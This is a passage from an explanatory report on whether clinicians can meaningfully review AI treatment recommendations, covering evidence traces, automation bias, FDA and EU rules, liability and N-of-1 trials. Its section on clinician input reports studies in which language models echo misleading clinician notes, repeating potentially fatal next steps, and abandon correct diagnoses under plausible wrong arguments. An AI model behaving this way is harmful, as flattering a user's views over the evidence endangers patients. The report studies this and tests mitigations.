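Counts of actual clicks are also low, though they come from other tasks. In *Physicians' use of a digital tool with information views*, physicians opened an average of 2.9 source links while summarizing a complex patient's chart, ranging from 0.9 to 5.8 depending on the case. In *When patrons "click" with the library's literature searches*, library users opened 10% of the links to scholarly papers that librarians had prepared for them, but 38% of the links to UpToDate, which summarizes evidence for clinicians. Readers therefore seem more likely to open a short summary than a full paper.

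Clinicians may read the evidence and still misjudge it if its presentation is persuasive. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), non-clinicians used AI to check factual claims, and some found evidence with statistics more credible even though it named no source. The "3 mg/dL" in the walking trace could have the same effect on a patient, and perhaps on a clinician.

### When the trace echoes the clinician

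Clinicians can also influence a language model's advice by telling it what they think before asking for its opinion. Lopez, Everett and colleagues tested this in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (March 2026), using 61 difficult published cases and 21 configurations of eight models. Each model analyzed each case first alone, then with a clinician's notes and an instruction to reach its own conclusions.

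Expert notes that included the correct diagnosis increased how often the models listed it by an average of 20.4 percentage points. Some of this gain probably came from copying the answer in the notes. Misleading notes that left out the correct diagnosis reduced the rate by 5.4 points on average and by 29.8 points for GPT-4o. With expert notes, at least three of the models' recommended next steps matched the clinician's in 53.8% of simulations, up from 20.3%.

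The misleading notes also contained harmful next steps, which clinicians had graded by severity. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the potentially fatal steps at least once in its 20 runs, while Gemini 3 Pro, at its higher reasoning setting, repeated 11%. Newer models may be less influenced by misleading notes.

A clinician might type, "This patient's glucose is up because he sits all day. I'm thinking of recommending more walking." The model may then search for evidence about walking, find the cohort study and recommend 1,000 more steps. Every link in the trace works, and the advice looks like a second opinion, even though the clinician's own idea determined what the system searched for. Another possible cause, such as a new medicine that raises glucose, may never have come up.

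A system's agreement with a clinician is much weaker evidence when the system is echoing the clinician than when it reached its answer independently. Suppose the clinician answers a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time and the system 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right in 72% of cases and both are wrong in 2%, so when they agree they are right 97% of the time (72/74). If the system copies the clinician, they always agree but are right only 80% of the time. To tell these cases apart, a reviewer needs to see what the clinician had typed before the system answered.

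Making a model harder to persuade can also make it harder to correct. Lopez and colleagues also had a clinician argue with each model about its diagnosis. GPT-4o always changed a wrong diagnosis when given a correct argument, but it also changed a correct diagnosis 97% of the time when given a plausible wrong argument. GPT-5 with reasoning accepted only 6% to 7% of the wrong arguments, but it also accepted only 26% to 28% of the correct ones.

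### Time and workload

Linked sources can make finding information faster. Duke University's Scout answers questions about a patient's record and links every claim to its source. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier randomized crossover trial in which Scout reduced the time per task by 37.6% without a meaningful loss of accuracy. However, Scout does not recommend treatments, and finding the date of a patient's last foot examination is quicker than deciding whether a cohort study applies to that patient.

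Clinicians have little time to inspect the evidence. Common Sense Family Doctor's *How are clinicians utilizing AI to answer medical questions?* (2026) describes an observational study from around 2000, in which family physicians spent an average of less than two minutes on each question they pursued. In *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, 16 of 20 professionals said that nobody would use an AI tool unless it was simple and worked smoothly with existing records. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, concludes that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to check. A longer trace could therefore lead to less checking.

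Whether review is worth the time depends on how many errors it catches. Suppose that reading a trace takes one minute and that a well-designed one helps the clinician reject four more of the ten wrong recommendations in the earlier example. Reviewing all 100 would take 100 minutes, or 25 minutes for each additional error caught. That time is well spent on insulin doses but hard to justify for small changes in walking. At PerCaM-Health's rate of about 47 recommendations per patient, a clinic would have to choose which ones to review fully.

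### Who can judge a causal graph?

Expertise gives some protection against bad advice. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Nagendran and colleagues, however, found no relationship between doctors' experience and the AI's influence on their prescriptions.

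Many clinicians consult AI on subjects outside their expertise. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that this was common among 950,000 OpenEvidence users. About 70% of surgeons' questions were on nonsurgical topics, according to Common Sense Family Doctor. Junior staff may be the least able to recognize a bad explanation, although a senior nurse in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* said they need explanations most.

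None of these experiments asked clinicians to judge a causal graph, which requires several kinds of knowledge:

| Question about the edge from steps to glucose | Who can best answer it |
|---|---|
| Is the effect medically plausible? | A clinician who treats diabetes |
| Did something else change both steps and glucose? | The patient and the clinician together |
| Are 14 days of readings enough to estimate the effect? | A statistician or epidemiologist |
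| Does the software handle the direction of the effect correctly? | An engineer with access to the code |

A clinician can deal with the first two questions during an appointment. The other two are better settled before the system is used, because few clinicians could answer them from a diagram. An attractive graph might even make this worse, if a clinician who finds every arrow plausible assumes that the numbers are sound too.

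### A trial that could refute the case for peer groups

Zheng, who wants models to show groups of similar patients, proposes a randomized trial of the idea. Clinicians in fields such as cardiology, nephrology and ophthalmology would review the same cases with the same predictions. Some would see only a risk score, and others would see a peer group and its outcomes. The cases would be uncertain enough to justify consulting a colleague, escalating care or deferring a decision.

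Zheng predicts that clinicians with peer groups will be more confident and better at judging when to defer. This prediction would be wrong if peer groups improved neither confidence nor the quality of decisions, or if they led to less appropriate decisions.

Confidence is a poor measure of success here. If peer groups made clinicians more confident but no more accurate, the result could be dangerous, but it would not clearly count as a refutation under Zheng's criteria. A stricter test would require better decisions, include misleading peer groups such as the pneumonia patients with asthma, and report correct acceptance and correct rejection of recommendations separately.

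Such a trial would need to be fairly large. Measuring a correct-rejection rate near 50% to within 5 percentage points takes about 385 decisions on wrong advice. If 10% of the advice were wrong, the trial would need about 3,850 decisions in total, and more if each clinician made many of them. Planting extra errors would reduce that number, but clinicians who notice frequent errors may become more suspicious than they would be in practice.

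### Designs that may help

Some of the best-tested remedies are for echoing. Lopez and colleagues recommend that clinicians using a suggestible model get its opinion before sharing their own. The researchers also told three models that the clinician was inexperienced or unsure. With these instructions, the share of moderately harmful suggestions that models repeated in more than half of their runs fell from 24.2% to 1.2%, and the models still benefited from expert notes. For suggestions that could lead to death, the share barely changed, from 3.7% to 2.9%.

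Another remedy is to run the model 20 times and keep only the next steps that appear in more than half of the runs. Across all 21 configurations, filtering this way reduced the repetition of potentially fatal suggestions from 32.1% to 5.3% and kept 73% of the helpful ones. It multiplies the computation needed, and it fails when a model consistently makes the same mistake.

Asking the AI first keeps the clinician's ideas from influencing its advice, but that advice may then influence the clinician. It might be better for each to answer before seeing the other's answer. The clinician would write down a plan for the patient's glucose, the system would produce its advice from the record alone, and the screen would then show where they differ. Everett and colleagues' results suggest that AI can help whether it answers before or after the clinician, but they don't establish which arrangement best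 prevents errors.

Other designs make sources quicker to check. *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* (Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman, 2026) tested software that opens the original note at the matching sentence when a clinician clicks a statement in a summary. The 46 participants, who included medical students, gave it an average usability score of 86 out of 100. The study didn't measure whether they caught more errors. The software highlights only the sentence it scores as closest in meaning, which may not be the one the statement was based on and may not fully support the statement.

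Chanda and colleagues suggest designs that address misleading citations more directly. A system could warn when its search found little, require an explicit check before a clinician changes their answer, and show whether a source proves the claim or only matches its topic. For the walking advice, the label on the cohort study might read: "Related to walking and new dysglycemia. Does not test whether walking lowers glucose that is already raised."

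Chanda and colleagues also outline an experiment that could show whether citations themselves change decisions. Clinicians would see correct and incorrect recommendations, each with evidence that supports it, evidence that contradicts it, evidence that only matches its topic, or no evidence. One version of the walking advice would cite the step-counter trials that found no improvement in HbA1c, and researchers could count how many clinicians still accepted it.

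## What must clinicians be able to review under the law?

In the United States, whether a clinician can review a recommendation partly determines whether the software that produced it is a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision-support software from device regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if it meets four criteria.

| Criterion | What the software must do | The walking advice |
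|---|---|---|
| 1. Inputs | Not acquire, process or analyze medical images, signals from laboratory test instruments, or signals or patterns from devices that measure the body | Fails, because it analyzes readings from a continuous glucose monitor |
| 2. Information | Display, analyze or print medical information, such as test results, guidelines or studies | Passes for the cohort study, but not for the stream of glucose readings |
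| 3. Purpose | Support or provide recommendations to a health care professional | Depends on whether it offers options or a single instruction |
| 4. Review | Enable that professional to review the basis independently, so that they need not rely primarily on the recommendation | Depends on the trace |

The FDA explains how it interprets these criteria in its guidance document *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces in full. The guidance isn't binding, but developers can use it to see which products the FDA intends to regulate. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the FDA issued it without seeking public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size.

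### The glucose sensor rules out the exemption

The walking advice fails the first criterion no matter how good its trace is. The FDA treats one laboratory glucose result as medical information, but it treats repeated readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern. The frequency of measurement matters, so software that interprets a hospital patient's daily blood panel can be exempt, while software that looks for deterioration in hourly pulse and oxygen readings is a device.

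A simpler version of the walking system that used only the latest laboratory glucose result and average daily steps might pass the first two criteria for exemption. The FDA's examples of exempt software include one program that uses laboratory glucose results to suggest next steps in pre-diabetes and another that uses a lung patient's average daily steps to suggest follow-up. But a blood test every few months can't show whether this patient's glucose is lower on active days, so the trace would lose its second line. The exemption for software that clinicians can review is therefore hardest to get for systems that show them the most patient data.

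Software that fails the criteria can still be sold legally, but the FDA can require evidence of safety and effectiveness first. The agency chooses not to enforce its requirements for some low-risk products.

### What the software should disclose

To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that the software or its labeling provide:

- the purpose of the software, and the clinicians and patients it is for
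- the inputs it needs, how to obtain them, why they matter and what quality they must have
- a plain-language account of how the developers built and validated the algorithm, with the data they used and the results of clinical studies
- relevant facts about this patient, including any missing, corrupted or unexpected values

The FDA wants software to present the most useful information first, with more detail available, so that clinicians aren't overloaded. It expects developers to provide an explanation even if the algorithm is proprietary. They can take another approach if it still lets clinicians independently review the basis for the recommendations.

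The program for lung patients shows what the FDA has in mind. It displays the patient's average steps, the measurement date and how the device collected the data. It also compares the patient with similar people and warns about days with missing step counts or high variability. The note in the walking trace about low step counts on days 6 to 8 would serve the same purpose.

The FDA also describes two programs that disclose too little. One, trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, suggests follow-up after a mammogram, but a clinician can't see which facts from the record it used, whether the validation data were independent, or which variables influenced the result. The other ranks treatments for depression without providing the full studies or identifying which studies best match the patient. By this standard, PerCaM-Health's list of edges would disclose far too little, and so would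 "13% lower odds" without a link to the cohort study.

These recommendations fit the first two lines of the trace better than the third. None specifically covers the causal assumptions behind an estimate, a range around it, or proof that the stated basis produced the advice. A developer could disclose everything on the list and still leave a clinician unable to judge the estimate of "3 mg/dL lower". The FDA also says some developers may need usability tests, but it doesn't ask for evidence that clinicians make better decisions.

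### Single recommendations

The 2022 version of the guidance required software to offer more than one option. A developer could meet that requirement by adding options that no clinician would choose. Under the 2026 version, the FDA won't enforce device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. For example, a program may recommend one specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotic use.

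*Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, a commentary by the law firm Cooley, describes such software as exempt, but the FDA promises only not to enforce the requirements. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Responds to FDA Request for Input* (2026) asks the agency to make that policy permanent.

The leniency wouldn't clearly cover the instruction "walk 1,000 more steps a day", because a patient with raised glucose usually has other reasonable options, such as changing diet or medication. A ranked list for the clinician to consider, like the one PerCaM-Health produces, would fit the third criterion better.

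### Time pressure and automation bias

The FDA excludes software for urgent decisions from the exemption because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. A program that predicts a heart attack within 24 hours is therefore regulated as a device, and so is a sepsis alarm, even one that displays its reasons. A program that estimates a patient's long-term risk of a heart attack from blood pressure and smoking history can be exempt.

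The FDA is concerned about automation bias, which it expects to increase when people have to act quickly. Its definition includes failing to act because no alert appeared. Cooley objects that the FDA supports this concern with a single 2004 article from an aerospace institute. That is weak support, but clinicians in later experiments did follow wrong advice, even in studies without an emergency.

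Those experiments cast more doubt on the FDA's other assumption, that clinicians with enough time will review the advice independently. In its examples of exempt software, the agency expects the clinician to have sufficient time and training. But a clinician may have only a minute for a decision even when it can wait.

### The same advice sent straight to a patient

If the system sends its advice to the patient instead, it also fails the third criterion, which covers only software for health care professionals. The software is then a device even if the patient can follow every link in the trace.

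A developer might try to use the FDA's separate policy for low-risk wellness products. Faegre Drinker's *Key Updates in FDA's 2026 General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) advises companies to limit their claims to general wellness and avoid referring to specific diseases. "Walking more can help you stay fit" would fit that policy, but "Walk 1,000 more steps to lower your raised glucose" probably wouldn't.

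A wellness product may also suggest seeing a professional when a reading falls outside the range for wellness use. But the notification can't name a condition, describe the reading as abnormal or include a clinical threshold. The American Hospital Association doubts that patients or clinicians would find such a message very useful. The policy gives developers a reason to leave out information that a useful trace would include.

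### The end of the source-attribute rule

Another US rule requires developers to describe the tool itself. Since January 2025, federally certified electronic health record software has had to give users 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool it offers. They include who developed and funded the tool, which patients it is for, what data it was trained on, how well it performed and how the developer will monitor it.

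This requirement ends on December 28, 2026, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) removed it, along with a duty to manage the tools' risks, in a deregulatory rule called HTI-5. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) also reports the removal.

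ONC's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the information during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. Most public comments opposed the change. Some commenters pointed out that the main readers were hospital staff who choose tools and monitor their safety. This is a good objection because these staff can examine validation data before a tool reaches the clinic, which a clinician can't do during an appointment.

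Nonalgorithmic argues that the nondiscrimination rule is now the only federal floor for many tools that the FDA doesn't review. That slightly overstates the change, because software must still let clinicians review the basis for its recommendations to qualify for the Cures Act exemption. But developers can decide for themselves that their software qualifies, so the FDA may never see what they disclose. Hospitals can fill some of the gap by requiring the 31 attributes in their contracts and asking for updated ones whenever the model changes.

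### The European Union

The EU's AI Act makes human oversight one of the requirements for "high-risk" systems, rather than exempting software because a clinician can review it. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is usually high-risk, because EU device law requires an outside body to assess it. A system that advises clinicians on walking as a treatment for raised glucose would probably be high-risk.

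| Duty for high-risk systems | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Logging | The system records events automatically, and developers and hospitals keep the logs under their control for at least six months |
| Transparency | Hospitals can interpret the output and receive instructions that cover accuracy, limitations and known risks |
| Human oversight | The people in charge can understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or override its output |

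The Act also requires hospitals to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It doesn't set a minimum time for review or specify what a clinical trace must contain. Six months of logs may not be enough for an auditor, since harm from a treatment can take longer to appear.

None of these duties applies to medical devices yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2027, but the EU's Digital Omnibus amendments move the date to August 2, 2028. For the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, the date moves from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. A separate duty to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system has applied since August 2, 2026. It would cover a chatbot that gave the patient walking advice, unless it was already obvious that the patient was talking to an AI.

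Article 86 of the Act gives a right to an explanation to the person affected by a decision, not the reviewing clinician. A patient can ask the hospital for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the patient considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

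This right covers only systems listed in Annex III, such as those for emergency triage or for deciding who is eligible for public health services. Ordinary clinical decision support is classed as high-risk under a different rule, so this right normally wouldn't cover the walking advice. Article 86 isn't in the postponed chapter, but it depends on that chapter's classification of high-risk systems, so it may have little effect before December 2027.

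The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions. This right usually wouldn't cover an AI health recommendation that a clinician reviews. But the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. A patient could argue that the same applies to a recommendation that clinicians approve without really reviewing it, but it's unclear whether a court would agree.

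In a 2025 case, also about credit, the court held that people must receive an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, and that a complex formula isn't enough. The court suggested that showing how different personal data would have changed the result might be sufficient. Such a counterfactual explanation would not estimate what would improve a patient's health.

Neither the AI Act nor the GDPR defines a meaningful clinical explanation. A hospital could say that the system "compared your steps with your glucose readings", or it could disclose the cohort study and assumptions behind the estimate and say which data were missing. Only the second explanation would help someone judge the advice, but neither law lists those details as requirements.

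### Who should be accountable?

In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. The FDA's discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that it isn't guidance and doesn't propose policy changes. The agency received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

The FDA suggests rating devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could cause. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) explains that advice on adjusting a patient's long-acting insulin would rate high even though it is only information. Adding "talk to your doctor" wouldn't make an instruction less directive. Software for patients might also rate higher, because patients can't check the output.

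Provider groups want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*. They argue that the companies are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. ATA Action, a telehealth group, also wants manufacturers to be accountable, according to Pennic (2026) in *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*. The argument for developer accountability is strongest for faults that appear only across many patients. A clinician can notice one patient's foot ulcer, but can't run a validation study or tell that a supplier changed the model.

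Businesses put more weight on the human reviewer. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), which draws on the views of device makers, AI developers and health systems, asks the FDA to consider whether a qualified person reviews an output before anyone acts on it. It also opposes treating software as riskier just because patients use it. It argues that a tool that prepares information for a later appointment poses less risk than one that recommends an immediate change of medication.

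That distinction is reasonable, but a reviewer reduces risk only by catching errors. If the FDA gave developers credit for having a reviewer without checking how many errors reviewers catch, developers could provide less evidence while clinicians took on more of the risk.

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device reaches the market in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which advises developers, strongly supports this. It argues that studies before launch test only one version of a model and can bankrupt a company, while monitoring catches failures that nobody predicted. Both points have merit, but the first patients would face more uncertainty, and their clinicians would have less evidence to review.

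Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients also commented. Their interests don't fully match those of developers or clinicians. A patient harmed by bad advice needs someone to be accountable, and may find no one is if the developer blames the clinician's review and the clinician blames the software.

The FDA decides what evidence a device needs, but state law mostly determines who pays after malpractice. In the EU, the new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product if it goes on the market after December 9, 2026. Under the directive, courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or its link to the harm when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

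### Can a right to review shift the blame?

A right to review can shift blame to a clinician who had no realistic way to find the error. Under the "learned intermediary" doctrine in most US states, the maker of a prescription drug or device can usually meet its duty to warn patients by adequately warning their doctor. A software developer might similarly argue that the trace disclosed the problem and the clinician approved the advice anyway. Courts have not yet settled how the doctrine applies to AI recommendations.

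Whether that argument is fair depends on the error. Suppose the patient has a foot ulcer, the trace shows last week's note about it, and the clinician approves the extra walking without reading the note. The clinician had the information and training to prevent the harm. If the same note was one of 40 links and the hospital allowed a minute for each review, the hospital shares the responsibility. If the software instead reversed the effect of the patient's own data, as PerCaM-Health's printed formula does, the developer is responsible, because a clinician couldn't have discovered the error from the trace.

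The Cures Act exemption relies on the clinician's review where the FDA would otherwise oversee the software. If the clinician can't review the advice in practice, there may be no effective check on it.

Records of what reviewers do would help show whether a check works. The blog Nonalgorithmic reports that in Medicare's trial of AI-assisted approval for treatments, the AI approved 62% of requests in Texas, and human clinical review raised this to 84%. Reviewers therefore approved more than half of the requests that the AI hadn't. The blog recommends that hospitals record overrides, reversals and the time each review took.

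A log might show that the clinician approved the walking advice after eight seconds, which a lawyer could present as carelessness. If the same log showed 60 other recommendations waiting that morning, it would also be evidence against the hospital that set the workload.

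## Why treat a recommendation as a hypothesis, and how can it be tested?

A clinician who approves the walking advice after eight seconds is treating it as a conclusion. Khatibi and colleagues call their system's estimates "structured counterfactual hypotheses" and say that these can't replace randomized evidence. The argument for their view has three steps:

1. The estimate assumes that there is no hidden confounding, which the data can't confirm. Gutman, Sheiba and colleagues (2025), in *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations*, explain that adding more patients doesn't remove the bias it causes.
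2. The trace exposes this assumption without proving it. A line such as "assumes no illness" prompts the clinician to ask about colds, but it doesn't help with a cause that nobody in the room thinks of.
3. If the assumption is false, the harm falls on the patient.

The argument for treating a recommendation as a hypothesis is strongest for estimates like "3 mg/dL lower", which a model produced for one patient and nobody has tested. It is much weaker for advice that randomized trials support, such as most guideline drug treatment. Researchers have tested the average effect of those treatments, so the clinician only has to judge whether this patient resembles the people in the trials.

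### Rewriting the walking advice

A hypothesis must include a predicted effect, a time by which the effect should appear, and a result that would count against it. The recommendation "Walk 1,000 more steps a day" can't turn out to be false, because it predicts nothing.

The third line of the trace gives an effect (3 mg/dL lower) and a time (next week), but hardly any result next week could count against that prediction. If this patient's daily average glucose has a standard deviation of 12 mg/dL, as assumed earlier, next week's average could be anywhere from 16 mg/dL lower to 10 mg/dL higher than this week's, even if walking works exactly as predicted.

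A rule of thumb gives the number of days needed for an 80% chance of detecting an effect:

days of each kind ≈ 16 × (standard deviation / effect)²

For 3 mg/dL, that is 256 active days and 256 quiet ones, or about 17 months. A larger contrast in steps makes the test far shorter. If the effect is proportional, a difference of 4,000 steps should change glucose by 12 mg/dL, and 16 days of each kind are enough. The advice could then read:

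- **Hypothesis:** this patient's average glucose is 12 mg/dL lower on days with 9,000 steps than on days with 5,000.
- **Test:** eight blocks of five days, half active and half quiet, with a coin toss deciding the order within each pair of blocks. Ignore the first day of each block, since the effect of walking can carry over to the next day.
- **Deadline:** day 40.
- **Supports it:** glucose at least 8 mg/dL lower on active days.
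- **Counts against it:** glucose less than 4 mg/dL lower on active days, or higher.
- **Stop if:** the patient has foot pain, broken skin, chest pain or a glucose reading below 70 mg/dL.

A result between 4 and 8 mg/dL would be inconclusive, because the margin of error is about ±8 mg/dL. The patient would average 7,000 steps a day during the test, close to the usual number.

### Checking against trials, and watching what happens

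Before asking a patient for 40 days of effort, a clinician can compare the prediction with existing trials. In the pooled step-counter trials, patients walked 1,822 more steps a day. If average glucose falls by 3 mg/dL for every 1,000 extra daily steps, as the model predicts, theirs should have fallen by 5.5 mg/dL. That equals about 0.19 percentage points of HbA1c, since one point corresponds to about 29 mg/dL. The trials found no improvement in HbA1c. This result counts against the model if their margin of error was smaller than 0.19 points. Otherwise, the effect may be real but too small for those trials to detect.

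Another option is to make the change and monitor it. The patient starts walking more, the clinician sets a stopping rule like the one above, and both look at the readings after a month. This is a good way to catch harm, but it provides weak evidence of benefit because regression to the mean or other new habits could also explain an improvement. For walking, monitoring may be enough, since most patients have other reasons to walk.

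An N-of-1 trial tests whether a treatment causes an effect in one patient. According to the National Academy of Medicine's *Expanding the Role of N-of-1 Trials in the Precision Medicine Era*, the patient usually receives each reversible treatment several times, in random order. In the walking test, the patient may catch a cold, but the coin toss makes the cold as likely to fall in an active block as in a quiet one.

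The method suits stable, long-term conditions and treatments that start and stop working quickly, but not outcomes that change slowly. *Digital N‐of‐1 trials and their application in experimental physiology*, which discusses exercise and glucose, recommends a conventional trial when the outcome is HbA1c. Patients also can't be blinded to whether they are walking. If this patient also eats more carefully on active days, the effect of the food will look like an effect of walking.

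### A statin trial with an unexpected answer

Frances Wood and colleagues (2020), in *N-of-1 Trial of a Statin, Placebo, or No Treatment to Assess Side Effects*, studied 60 people who had stopped taking cholesterol-lowering statins because of side effects. Over a year, each person took a statin for four months, a placebo for four and no tablets for four, in random order. They used a phone to score their symptoms from 0 to 100 every day.

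| Months | Average symptom score |
|---|---|
| No tablets | 8.0 |
| Placebo | 15.4 |
| Statin | 16.3 |

The patients were right that they felt worse on statins, scoring 8.3 points higher than with no tablets. But they also scored 7.4 points higher on placebo, so about 90% of the increase came from taking a tablet and not from the drug. The remaining 0.9-point difference could easily be chance. Six months after the trial, half of the patients were back on statins.

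A trace built from these patients' own records would have linked statins to their symptoms, with correct dates and readings, and a system might have advised the patients to stop taking them. Only the placebo months could have revealed the mistake. But the trial had no comparison group for the decision to restart, so it can't show how many patients would have gone back to statins after an ordinary conversation with a doctor.

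### When N-of-1 trials don't help

About a dozen randomized trials have compared N-of-1 trials with usual care. In one, Kravitz and colleagues assigned 215 people with chronic muscle or joint pain to either an N-of-1 trial or usual care. Patients in the N-of-1 group worked with their clinicians to choose two treatments, alternated between them and recorded the results in a phone app.

After 26 weeks, pain interfered with daily life slightly less in the N-of-1 group, according to the main report, *Effect of Mobile Device–Supported Single-Patient Multi-crossover Trials on Treatment of Chronic Musculoskeletal Pain* (2018). The difference was 1.4 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 10 (95% confidence interval from 2.9 points better to 0.2 points worse). Patients in that group also reported more shared decision-making about their medicines. The approach can't help much if the two treatments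 work about equally well, and Kravitz and colleagues point out that one patient's trial may be too short to give a clear answer.

Two studies summarized by PCORI, a US research funder, had mixed results. In one, people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, tested suspected triggers such as caffeine on themselves. They had fewer episodes in the last four weeks than a control group, but their quality of life was no better. In the other, people with inflammatory bowel disease alternated between two diets. Only 39% completed the trial, and 44% dropped out before finishing two treatment periods. Walking more on some days is easier than changing a whole diet, but some patients would still drop out of a 40-day plan.

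### Building a tool around an ideal trial

A developer can make a system's advice easier to test by deciding at the start which trial the system should imitate. Researchers who estimate average effects from health records often begin by describing the randomized trial they would run if they could. Gutman and colleagues extend this idea to software that recommends treatments. Their example is patients hospitalized with heart failure who develop kidney injury. Doctors must decide how much diuretic to give these patients, because removing excess fluid can reduce blood flow to the organs.

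The framework starts with four requirements, and the walking system meets few of them.

| Requirement | Why it matters | The walking advice |
|---|---|---|
| One decision at a defined time | It fixes what information the system can use and limits the possible confounders | Fails, because new advice arrives every few days |
| A few options that suit most patients | Each option needs enough patients to learn from | Passes, with five possible changes |
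| No clear guideline | Similar patients then receive different treatments, so the records show how each one works | Doubtful, because guidelines already favor walking |
| An outcome that clinicians find meaningful | The system will try to improve this outcome | Weak, because one week's average glucose matters little |

If the question fails, the developer should change it or give up. If it passes, the system estimates how likely doctors were to give each treatment to a patient like this one. If they chose the same treatment for 98% of such patients, for example, the records contain too little about the alternative, so the system makes no recommendation. Gutman and colleagues call this deferring and add that doctors rarely need help with such patients.

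The developer then simulates outcomes for the real patients, so that the best treatment for each is known, and checks whether the method can find it with the data available. The system estimates the treatment effect for each patient only after this check. It gives the estimate as a range that allows for chance and a chosen amount of hidden confounding, and it also defers if the range includes both benefit and harm.

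For the walking advice, the range for similar patients ran from 1 to 5 mg/dL lower, so the system could recommend walking. If it allowed for a hidden factor that could shift the results by 2 mg/dL in either direction, the range would run from 7 mg/dL lower to 1 mg/dL higher, and the system would defer. PerCaM-Health has no such rule.

The framework evaluates a system by its "policy value", the average outcome patients would have if everyone followed the system's advice. This is a better target than accurate prediction, and the heart-failure results suggest an improvement on current treatment. But the policy value is estimated from the same kind of records and depends on the same assumption about hidden confounding, so a randomized trial would still have to confirm the improvement.

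### Starting from the clinician's hypothesis

Tim Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, argues that a system should often not lead with a recommendation, because doing so leaves the clinician to accept or reject an idea that isn't their own. In Miller's alternative, "evaluative AI", the clinician names a possible explanation or plan, and the system gives the evidence for and against it.

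One way to do this is to calculate the weight of each piece of evidence:

weight = log( probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true / probability if it is false )

Suppose the clinician suspects that a new steroid tablet, not inactivity, raised the patient's glucose. The sensor shows that the rise began the day after the first tablet. If that timing has a 60% chance when the steroid caused the rise and a 10% chance otherwise, it favors the steroid hypothesis by a factor of 6. But glucose is also high before breakfast, which is less typical of a morning steroid dose. If the corresponding chances for this reading are 20% and 40%, the factor falls to 3, provided the two pieces of evidence are independent. The clinician can see and question each piece of evidence.

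Thao Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested this method in *Towards the New XAI* by having people judge house prices. Those who received evidence for and against each option made more accurate decisions than those who received a recommendation. They relied less on wrong AI output, but they also ignored correct output slightly more often. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) applies the method to skin images. The user picks a possible diagnosis, and the software shows which features of the image support or oppose it.

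The house-price result is encouraging, but the participants chose from a short list of answers. A clinician may never think of the right hypothesis, and a system that evaluates only the clinician's ideas won't supply it. In the experiments by Lopez and colleagues, telling language models what the clinician suspected also made them echo the clinician. Asking for evidence against the clinician's idea should help, unless the model biases that evidence too.

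### Is "hypothesis" just a disclaimer?

A developer can print "hypothesis for clinician review" on every screen without changing the software, and then blame the clinician when something goes wrong. PerCaM-Health is open to this criticism because its paper describes no step that compares a prediction with the patient's later glucose readings, so a failed hypothesis would leave no record. A hospital can check whether the developer tests these hypotheses by asking how many predictions failed last year and what changed as a result.

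Clinicians also can't test every hypothesis separately. Testing PerCaM-Health's 47 or so recommendations for one patient, at 40 days each, would take more than five years. A trial could still test the software as a whole by randomly assigning patients to the system's advice or usual care and comparing their HbA1c after six months. Testing a single recommendation in one patient makes more sense for a treatment that is costly or unpleasant and may continue for years, such as a statin.

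### Utah's prescription renewals

Waiting for a clinician can itself do harm, for example when a patient runs out of blood pressure tablets. Utah officials use this argument to support letting AI renew prescriptions. Renewals account for roughly 80% of medication activity, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). Utah's pilot with Doctronic began in January 2026 and covers 191 common drugs.

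Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the results of the first five months. For every 100 requests, they work out roughly as follows:

| What the AI did | What the reviewing physician thought | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | Agreed | 66 |
| Recommended renewal | Wanted more information | 6 |
| Passed the request to a physician | Agreed | 19 |
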